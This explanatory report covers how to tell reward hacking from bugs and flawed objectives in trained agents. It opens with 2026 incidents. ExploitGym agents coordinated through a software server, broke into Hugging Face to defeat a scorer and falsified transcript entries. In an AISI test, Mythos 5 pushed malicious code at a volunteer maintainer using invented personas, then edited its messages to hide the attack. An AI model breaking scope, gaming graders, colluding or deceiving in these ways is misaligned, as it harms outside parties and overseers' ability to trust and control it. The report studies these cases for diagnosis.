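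Blaming the set-up also doesn't settle who was responsible for it. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's own containment, its monitoring, and how it approves tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic accepted a similar criticism of itself, writing that either company could have prevented the incidents by checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs during the tests.

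Irregular said that every disclosure had the same cause, but it published its account before Google's case involving Irregular became public in September, so the statement can't settle what caused that case.

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached the internet through one firm's tests, which is good evidence that the tests were at fault. It is unlikely that three companies separately trained models with the same defect and that it showed up only there. But this evidence only concerns how the models got out, and only Anthropic published enough to judge what they did next.

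### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Its agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access and got any software they needed from an internal server. On 8 July they began to exploit a flaw in that server, previously unknown to its developer, and reached the internet that way rather than through a connection left open by mistake. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's systems.

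The best outside evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had used the software server as a message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

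ExploitGym's instructions were stricter than those in Anthropic's tests. Under them, each agent could use only one specified flaw and would fail if it used another method. Wijk and colleagues found from the transcripts that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined because they thought it would help the group find ways to cheat. This is evidence against the suggestion in Fortune (2026) in July that the models might not even have considered what they did to be cheating. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase joined quickly, but at least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused.

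Few others seem to have stopped by choice. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, and some of them waited for their access to return.

### Answers or the scorer

OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the benchmark's grader worked.

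The transcripts support the second view fairly strongly. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents knew how to produce the flag for any task, so they did not need to steal flags. Many were also confident their own task was impossible, which would make it pointless to look for an honest solution. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how to get past this check.

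The agents broke into another company largely to defeat such a check, but OpenAI was not using one. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had worked out.

The two accounts overlap, since in the first hours agents did ask one another for public material related to their tasks. But the accounts call for different fixes. If the agents had been looking for answers, OpenAI could have reduced the temptation by keeping answers off the internet. Since they were mainly trying to fool the scorer, removing the impossible tasks would have done more, because most agents could pass honestly only if their task was solvable.

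There are two reasons for caution about the independent findings. First, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents look better than they were. Second, about 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified. All the falsified entries the researchers noticed were small, obvious tests meant to deceive the automated scorer. The agents showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, which is the more important evidence about motive.

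### How OpenAI divides the blame

OpenAI blames both the test and the models. The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's internal runs. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more time to work.

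OpenAI's staff missed chances to stop this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the server. It took that copy of the server offline, fixed the faults it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents began to use a different flaw the next day.

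On the model's side, OpenAI describes persistence that turned into rule-breaking, and habits the models had learned in training. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to access the original, copied it exactly and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time but had no tool for setting it. It took control of the machine to change the time and was also rewarded. Such out-of-bounds probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

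In these examples, faults in the test are hard to separate from faults in the model. The training tasks had faults such as missing tools and leaky environments, and the reward depended on the result, however the agent got it. Part of what OpenAI blames on the model therefore began with a faulty training set-up. The distinction still matters for the repair because fixing the software does not change what the policy has already learned, as with GPT-5.1's calculator hacking.

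In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also ran the test with the software and instructions it uses in its products, and found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The set-up evidently has a large influence on whether the model breaks out. But the research model had already broken an explicit rule about which flaw to use, so the result doesn't show that the set-up alone was at fault, and a policy that behaves well only under detailed supervision is still a risk without it.

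OpenAI's explanation of how training produced the behaviour is based on its own analysis. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that question, and OpenAI had limited their work mostly to the week of the attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes would address the cause.

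### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which seven models made 122 attempts to capture a flag in simulated networks between 25 and 28 July. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' security filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

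| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

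The instructions were clearer about what to attack than those in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI writes that the prompt listed the simulated networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. But the prompt did not include rules for how agents could use the internet, or an instruction to leave real people alone. AISI had thought that models with safety training would not need such instructions.

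AISI had also made a mistake in some of the prompts that led agents to believe they could not solve the task without going outside its scope. This resembles the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, and AISI thinks it probably encouraged the misconduct. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain what happened at AISI, and may not fully explain what happened in ExploitGym either.

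The runs show that agents can take unsanctioned action without an accidental internet connection, and that a connection alone is not enough to cause it, since 112 of the 122 runs contained none. This suggests that in the Irregular tests, the open connection made the break-ins possible, while the model, the task or the wording of the prompt helped determine whether one took place.

The gap between the two named models is evidence that they behave differently, though weaker evidence than the table suggests. If both models were equally prone to misbehave and every run were independent, there would be only about a 1 in 60 chance that Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten bad runs. But the runs were not independent. Most of the activity came from one agent, which left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In its only bad run, GPT-5.6 Sol also used login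 details that another company's agent had left in public.

AISI's results can't show what the models in Irregular's tests would have done if they had known the truth. Those models were told in their prompt that they were offline, while AISI's agents had internet access as part of the exercise. AISI is also unsure when its agents understood that their actions were real, and calls the evidence mixed. Editing old messages to hide an attack could mean that the agent knew its actions were real, but an agent playing an attacker in a simulation might do the same.

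The comparison is most useful for Mythos 5, which misbehaved in both AISI's and Anthropic's tests. Its conduct at AISI makes it harder to blame the malicious software it published in Anthropic's test entirely on the false statement that it was offline. Meta's model had no such second test, and the rates for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ sevenfold, so they are a poor guide to how a third model would behave.

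## Which tests told the causes apart

In nearly every case so far, somebody's first explanation was wrong or incomplete.

| Case | First reading | Final reading | Deciding evidence | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, pit worth +5 | Reward hacking | Learning failure | The computed optimal policy goes to the goal | Nothing about the cause |
| CoastRunners | The score reflects finishing the race | Misspecified objective | Circling outscored any normal race | How OpenAI worked out the best normal score |
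| Q*bert's blinking platforms | Unknown; players suspected the emulator | Bug in the 1980s game | One player's replay on a real console | Which part of the program is at fault |
| StarCraft escape | Training was going well | Flaw in the environment | Watching the games | Whether it came before the shield farming |
| Box surfing in hide-and-seek | Locked ramps had ended the contest | Simulator exploit | Watching the agents | Whether it was a fault, given the experiment's purpose |
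| Dota 2, level 25 | A strong agent with a sound reward | Implementation bug | OpenAI's disclosure; the published reward has no term for level | How much it slowed learning |
| NetHack | Software bug | Game rules that change at full moon | The game's dependence on the date | Why a little luck lowered the score |
| GPT-2 | None, because the researchers were asleep | Implementation bug | Output opposite to the design, after a refactor | The faulty code, which is unpublished |
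| GPT-5.1's calculator | Deception | Deception that a training bug rewarded | OpenAI's own tracing | Why the habit rose again in GPT-5.4 |
| Goblins | A harmless verbal tic | Misspecified objective, then spread to other settings | Reward scores for replies with and without creatures | Which quality of the replies earned the reward |
| DeepSeek's small prover | A newly discovered skill | Grader bug that training exploited | Zhu's reproduction of the missing warning | How many of the 13 extra proofs were valid |
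| Sakana's GPU code | Speed-ups of 10 to 100 times | Evaluation bug that the search exploited | Outsiders running the code | How much of the speed-up was real |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Scores measure skill | Faulty tests and copied answers | Repaired tasks and reruns without a network | How many passes rest on memory |
| Irregular's security tests | Faulty set-up | Faulty set-up, and some models that carried on regardless | The models' written reasoning | What OpenAI's and Meta's models believed |
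| Hugging Face | A search for answers | Mainly an attempt to fool the scorer | About 1,300 transcripts | How training produced the behaviour |

The training curve alone did not identify the cause in any of these cases. Most of the evidence that distinguished the causes came, or could have come, from five tests. Some take much more effort than others, so it makes sense to start with the easiest.

### Watching the behaviour

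Watching a few recorded episodes takes minutes, and it was enough to reveal the StarCraft escape. It also revealed box surfing, which had barely affected the researchers' statistics.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes policies trained to steer simulated cars onto a busy highway. The true objective included a short average commute, but the researchers deliberately rewarded high average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the on-ramp so that highway traffic never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the stopped cars never arrived. A chart of the reward would show only an improvement, but anyone watching the simulation would notice the stopped cars.

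Watching an agent often doesn't reveal why it behaves as it does. In the Atari game Riverraid, the same researchers rewarded agents for flying as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a simulator bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game continues. On a recording, this would look the same as an agent that never learned to fly, or software that was losing the agent's commands. The two pits in the gridworld also looked the same, so Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, mistook one of them for reward hacking.

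Watching an agent is more informative outside its training conditions, because it shows whether the agent still has its skills. The agent that Shah and colleagues gave an upside-down view got stuck, while the one that followed the wrong leader kept avoiding obstacles.

### Recomputing the reward

To test the reward code, the team saves every step of some episodes, including the state, action, next state and the reward that the learning algorithm received. Someone who has not seen the code then reimplements the reward from the design document and runs the new version on the saved steps. If the two rewards differ, one of the programs departs from the design, and the step where they differ usually shows which rule is wrong. If they agree on everything the agent did, the cause probably isn't the reward code, and the team should look at the objective, the environment or the training.

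In the gridworld with a pit miscoded as +10 instead of −10, one saved episode in which the agent falls into the pit is enough to expose the bug. Exposing the level-25 penalty in Dota 2 would take a saved game in which a hero reached level 25. It is therefore worth adding a few scripted episodes that together trigger every rule in the reward, including any the agent never triggers.

A second program is a better check on the first when the two are independent. Jueng rewrote the gridworld in a second programming language to run the experiments, but deliberately copied every constant from the original. This can catch mistakes in the algorithm, but a wrong constant would appear in both versions. George Tsoukalas did a more independent check by running DeepSeek's 49 proofs through SafeVerify, which did not rely on the warning messages that had misled the original grader.

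Software often changes the reward on its way from the environment to the learning algorithm, so the team should compare its value at both ends. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) sorted faults that developers had reported online and found several of this sort, including missing scaling, unnecessary scaling and processing steps in the wrong order. GPT-2's reversed reward would have looked right when it left the environment and wrong when it reached the learning algorithm.

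One fault on their list can be either a bug or a misspecified objective. To speed up learning, designers sometimes add a hint to each reward:

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here Φ, the potential, is a number for how promising a state is. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted hints add up to

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If Φ is zero whenever an episode ends, this sum is the same whatever the agent does, so the hints cannot change which policy is best. If Φ is 5 in some final state, the agent gains by ending the episode there. A recomputation exposes the mistake if the design requires Φ to end at zero. If the designers forgot that rule, both programs will reward the same early exit, and the objective is misspecified.

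### Comparing returns

Comparing returns, as in the gridworld, distinguishes a learning failure from behaviour that really does earn the highest return. This comparison settled which of the two explained the +5 pit, and it is the main evidence about CoastRunners. It can't distinguish a misspecified objective from a simulator exploit, because in both cases the agent earns a higher return than it would from the intended behaviour.

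It also can't exclude a bug in the learning algorithm. Jueng checked for one before editing the rewards, by training the agent on the original ones for 50,000 episodes with each of 10 seeds and comparing the result with the computed optimum. On average the agent had learned an optimal move in 98.5 percent of the squares, and no run got more than one square wrong. Faulty Q-learning code is therefore an unlikely cause of the +5 result. A team with a larger problem can do the same check by first running its algorithm on a small task with a known answer.

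When nobody can compute the optimum, a weaker agent's behaviour can sometimes serve as an example of what was intended. In the highway experiment, the small networks merged as they should. The large networks earned more training reward but did worse on the true objective, so the training reward was misspecified. This comparison works only if the team can measure the true objective separately, at least for a few episodes.

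### Replaying the behaviour elsewhere

If the strange behaviour earns the most reward and the reward code matches the design, the fault is in the objective or in the simulated world. Running the same policy in a different version of that world can help to tell which. The behaviour should still be rewarded there if the objective is misspecified, but a simulator exploit should stop working wherever the flaw is missing.

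The easiest variation is a finer time step. Many physics engines move objects in small jumps and check for collisions after each one. An object travelling at 10 metres per second moves 20 centimetres in a step of 0.02 seconds, so it can jump over a wall 10 centimetres thick. With a step of 0.005 seconds, it moves only 5 centimetres and the engine detects the collision. A trick that disappears when the step shrinks probably relied on this kind of error, and the ramps that went through walls in hide-and-seek would be good candidates. Box surfing would still work, because the rule that lets agents push themselves along while standing on a box is the same at any step size. Exposing it takes a second simulator with independently written rules of movement, or a real robot.

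For software, the equivalent is to remove a suspected component and check whether the behavior persists. Two tests did this without any training. A player reproduced the Q*bert glitch on a real console, without the emulator or the training wrapper. Zhu removed the program that passed proofs to Lean, found that the warning was still missing, and concluded that the fault was in Lean itself.

A trick that fails in a second simulator is not always an exploit, because policies can depend on harmless details of their training environment, as the NetHack network did on the phase of the moon. One control is to test the agent's ordinary behaviour in the second simulator too. If its normal walking carries over and only the strange leap fails, an exploit is likely, but if everything fails, the policy is fragile. Letting the policy choose its actions afresh also works better than replaying the recorded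 ones, since small differences between simulators soon make the recorded actions wrong for the scene.

A second system can have the same weakness as the first. Ramana Kumar designed a false proof to get past both Lean's kernel and an independently written checker, and it did.

### Repairing one fault and retraining

Repairing the suspected fault and retraining takes the most compute of any test, but it gives the best evidence that the fault caused the behaviour. The team should change nothing else, whereas OpenAI fixed several bugs at once in its Dota 2 project. It should also train several runs with and without the repair, because runs with identical settings can end very differently.

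Suppose all the faulty runs misbehave and none of the repaired ones do. If the repair had no effect and half of the runs were going to misbehave anyway, this split would still happen by chance half the time with one run on each side, once in 20 times with three, and once in 252 with five. Thomas and colleagues criticise earlier work on this point. In one study that planted faults in training programs to see whether tests would catch them, researchers ran each experiment only once.

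A successful repair can still suggest the wrong cause. In the gridworld, the optimal policy already went to the goal with the pit worth +5, but removing that reward would stop the agent from falling in and so look like proof that the objective was misspecified. It helps to try a second repair separately. If the designers leave the reward alone and improve exploration, the agent should find the goal when the pit is worth 5, but not when it is worth 20.

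A retrained agent may also exploit a different flaw, which doesn't mean the first diagnosis was wrong. OpenAI's agents switched to a new flaw a day after the company resumed testing on a repaired server. The new runs should start from fresh weights, because a policy can keep a behavior after it stops being rewarded.

Few teams can afford to train a large language model several times, but they can repair the test and leave the model unchanged. Dan and colleagues added one missing sentence to a coding task, and all five systems they tried then solved it. Repairing the test gives good evidence about the grader but none about what training taught the model.

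### Why bugs and gaming often occur together

Many of the cases in the table were both a bug and specification gaming. Optimisation finds bugs that testers miss, largely because training runs so many episodes. Suppose random play triggers a certain flaw once in a million episodes. A person who tests the game 1,000 times has a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it. An agent that trains for 25 million episodes, about as many as the hiders in hide-and-seek needed to learn to build shelters, will probably trigger it about 25 times. If the flaw earns a high reward, training makes the actions that led to it more likely, so the agent triggers it more often, and exploiting it can soon dominate the agent's behaviour.

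A bug that gives too much reward is easier to notice than one that gives too little, because the agent keeps going back for more. When the reward is too low, the agent tends to avoid that situation, and people may see nothing odd. The level-25 penalty was of this second type, which would help to explain why it went unnoticed in a strong agent. The bugs that show up as strange behaviour are therefore a biased sample that overrepresents those giving too much reward.

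Stronger agents are better at finding ways to exploit a flawed reward. Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed rewards in four environments and trained networks of different sizes on each. In five of the nine, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size. The Riverraid bug was a separate problem. Apart from that bug, the reward for peaceful flying agreed well with the game score, and only some of the agents found the trick with the stationary plane.

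A loophole can exist for a long time before a model exploits it. DeepSeek's previous prover apparently used the same weak checker without exploiting it. When a new model starts to cheat, the team should check whether the fault is also new.

Implementation bugs and specification gaming can also occur separately. In CoastRunners, the agent gamed the specification without any apparent bug. In SWE-Bench Pro, a bug stopped the software from installing its own tests, but no agent gained from it.

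### Checking the reward before training

Some mistakes can be found before training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues checked whether published driving rewards ranked a few simple outcomes sensibly and how much crash risk each reward would allow.

The same calculation works for the gridworld. With the pit at −10, reaching the goal returns 6.38, falling into the nearest pit returns −8.86 and wandering forever returns −2. An agent that falls in with probability p on its way to the goal can expect

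6.38 × (1 − p) − 8.86 × p

This equals −2 when p is 0.55. The reward therefore favours setting out for the goal even if the agent falls into the pit slightly more than half the time. A designer who wants the agent to set out only if the risk is below 5 percent would need a pit reward of about −188, which few people would guess.

Running this check on the written formula can reveal a misspecified objective. If running it on the code gives a different answer, the code has a bug. The check covers only outcomes that somebody thinks of, and nobody at OpenAI had anticipated the lagoon.

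Gleave and colleagues' distance measure, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares two whole reward functions without training an agent on either. It first puts each reward R into a standard form that removes the effect of hints like the potential above:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s, a and s′ are a state, an action and the next state, while S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps and turns it into a distance:

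√((1 − ρ) / 2)

Two rewards that differ only in scale or in hints have a distance of 0. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and a reward and its exact reverse have a distance of 1.

The gridworld has 80 possible combinations of square and move. Seven lead into a pit and two lead to the goal. If the sample covers each combination once, the EPIC distance between a design with pits at −10 and code with pits at +10 is about 0.87, so the two rewards are less alike than two unrelated ones. The distance is about 0.67 if −5 is miscoded as +5, and 0 if the designer wrote +20 and the code also has +20. EPIC can therefore separate a bug from a misspecified objective if the team has both versions of the reward, but it can't show whether the written reward is any good.

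The result depends heavily on the sample. If the steps come from a careful player who never enters a pit, the distance is 0 even with the sign error. A small distance doesn't rule out reward hacking either. Pan and colleagues found that agents hacked rewards that correlated strongly and positively with the true one, and that the correlation, measured over whole episodes rather than steps, was usually lower for trained agents than for the same agents early in training. Optimisation seems to lead the agent to situations where the two rewards disagree, and these may be rare in any sample the designers collect beforehand.

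### Fault lists and diagnosis tools

Software engineers have tried to make diagnosis more systematic by collecting faults that developers report. In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) reviewed 761 Stack Overflow and GitHub posts and issue reports and identified 27 faults of 11 types, such as too little exploration or updating the wrong network. None of the types is a badly chosen reward. Three of the 19 practitioners they surveyed raised problems with defining the task, including the reward, but the researchers considered these "not directly related to faults in DRL [deep reinforcement learning] programs".

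Thomas and colleagues, by contrast, gave the reward function its own category when they analysed 2,787 posts and other records, focusing on developers who use ready-made algorithms. The category includes rewards that arrive too rarely and rewards that do not cover everything the agent might do. Even specialists found the sorting difficult. Before discussion, the labellers' agreement was 0.546 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the usual advice is to reject data below 0.667. Discussion raised it to 0.926.

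Nikanjam and colleagues also built DRLinter, which inspects a program's code without running it. On 21 faulty programs, 15 of them with planted faults, it found 75 percent of the faults and raised no false alarms. It handles only DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. A tool like this cannot find a misspecified objective, because the code itself has no fault.

*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that monitors training for symptoms, such as an agent that keeps repeating itself or a reward that stays far below the maximum. The researchers tried it on 12 faults from 11 Stack Overflow posts, and it diagnosed 10 correctly, or 83 percent. With so few faults, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 55 to 95 percent. Nine of the 11 programs were for CartPole, a simple pole-balancing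 task, and none of the 12 faults was a misspecified reward. The posts don't list every fault in a program, so the researchers could not measure the tool's false alarm rate, but they judged most of the extra warnings relevant. In a separate test, 15 practitioners found 3.6 times as many faults with the tool as without it.

One of RLExplorer's two misses was a wrongly calculated discounted reward. It does not check this calculation because several formulas are valid, and only the designers know which they meant. It did warn that learning was going badly, which is useful but doesn't identify the cause.

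RLExplorer, a debugger for learning failures and coding mistakes, could also give misleading advice. When an agent keeps revisiting the same states, the tool warns that the agent may be stuck in a local optimum and need more exploration. The CoastRunners boat would presumably trigger this warning on every lap, but more exploration would not have helped because circling earned the most reward. A team should compare the returns of the observed and intended behavior before following the tool's advice.

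### Automated reading of logs

Pan and colleagues tested a different kind of automatic monitor. It compares a new policy with one that people have already approved, and raises an alarm if the two would choose very different actions in the same situations. They measured how often a detector gives a bad policy a higher score than an acceptable one, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. Every detector in their main comparison fell below 60 percent on at least one of five tasks. The one that did best on a simulation of COVID policy scored 88 percent there, but 57 percent on one of the traffic tasks. An alarm also shows only that the new policy is different, so a clever legitimate solution and an exploit could both set it off.

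Language models can read far more logs than people can, including logs of an agent's reasoning. They helped OpenAI compare replies with and without goblins, and helped Wijk and colleagues study the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. In both cases, people decided what the findings meant. That seems wise for now, since the model Wijk and colleagues used often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

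More log data doesn't always help a model find a fault. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which language models repaired programs with access to full execution records. The records improved results in only two of six combinations of dataset and model. The paper also cites a benchmark in which tools that scored well by themselves often failed to help an AI investigator.

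The log's contents probably matter more than its length. If it records each part of the reward separately, someone can add up how much each part contributed to the return. For the StarCraft agents that farmed shields, the points for damage would have exceeded the enemy's total health and shields.

### Explanations and a planned benchmark

When watching isn't enough, software that explains an agent's choices might help. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) tested this with two agents that played Space Invaders, one normal and one that could not see its own ship. The researchers trained the flawed agent for longer, until its average score almost matched the normal agent's. They chose this flaw because it was hard for people to notice in the agent's play.

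Thirty people without expertise in machine learning watched a video of each of two agents, knowing that one had a malfunction. Seventeen (57 percent) picked the malfunctioning agent, but nobody identified what it couldn't see. Random guessing among the four possible answers to that second question should have produced about seven correct answers, so the videos may have misled people.

The participants then looked at 20 explanations. Each showed a real moment from the game beside an altered picture, generated to be as similar as possible while making the agent choose a different action. For the normal agent, the altered picture might show the ship in a different place. For the flawed agent, the ship was always in the same place in both pictures, because its position did not affect what the agent did. Afterwards, 27 participants (90 percent) picked out the flawed agent, and 60 percent named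 the flaw.

A second group of 30 saw explanations that were easier to produce, which used the most similar real moment in which the agent had acted differently. Their success rate fell from 63 to 47 percent. The drop could be due to chance, but it suggests that a poor explanation is sometimes worse than none. The participants also had an easier question than most teams face. They knew that a fault existed and had a healthy agent to compare with, and the flaw was in what the agent could see, not in its reward.

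Rachum and colleagues cite this study in their proposal for EvalXRL, published in August 2026, a benchmark for comparing explanation methods. They plan to plant a fault in a working agent and give a language model the code, the agent and one explanation method. The model may use the method as often as it likes within a budget, and then submits a repaired agent. The repair score is

(performance after repair − performance with the fault) / (performance without the fault − performance with the fault)

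with values below 0 or above 1 cut off. If the faulty agent scores 2, the healthy one 10 and the repaired one 8, the repair earns 0.75. To isolate what the explanations contribute, the researchers will subtract the score of a model that received no explanation method. At the other extreme, one model will receive a plain description of the fault, which should show how much of the difficulty lies in diagnosis and how much in making the repair.

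The nine proposed faults cover several of the causes in this report. In one, the software clips rewards, so a treasure worth 10 counts the same as one worth 1. In another, the discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99, so a treasure of 10 five steps away adds 0.02 to the return, less than the 0.09 from a treasure of 1 two steps away. Others involve a sensor that reads 5°C too high, an agent trained on summer weather and used in winter, and rewards that encourage hovering near small treasures.

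The researchers published the EvalXRL design before they had any results. They predict, among other things, that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom unrelated to the cause.

The benchmark would measure repair, and a good repair doesn't require a correct diagnosis. A model that treated the +5 pit as reward hacking and deleted the 5 points would probably get full marks. The researchers considered scoring whether the model identified the cause, but expected such judgements to be subjective and brittle, so they will record them only as notes.

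Planted faults are also easier to judge than real ones, because the unaltered program shows what the designers intended. The researchers acknowledge that their list omits many faults that occur in practice, such as errors in data processing and mismatches between training and deployment software.
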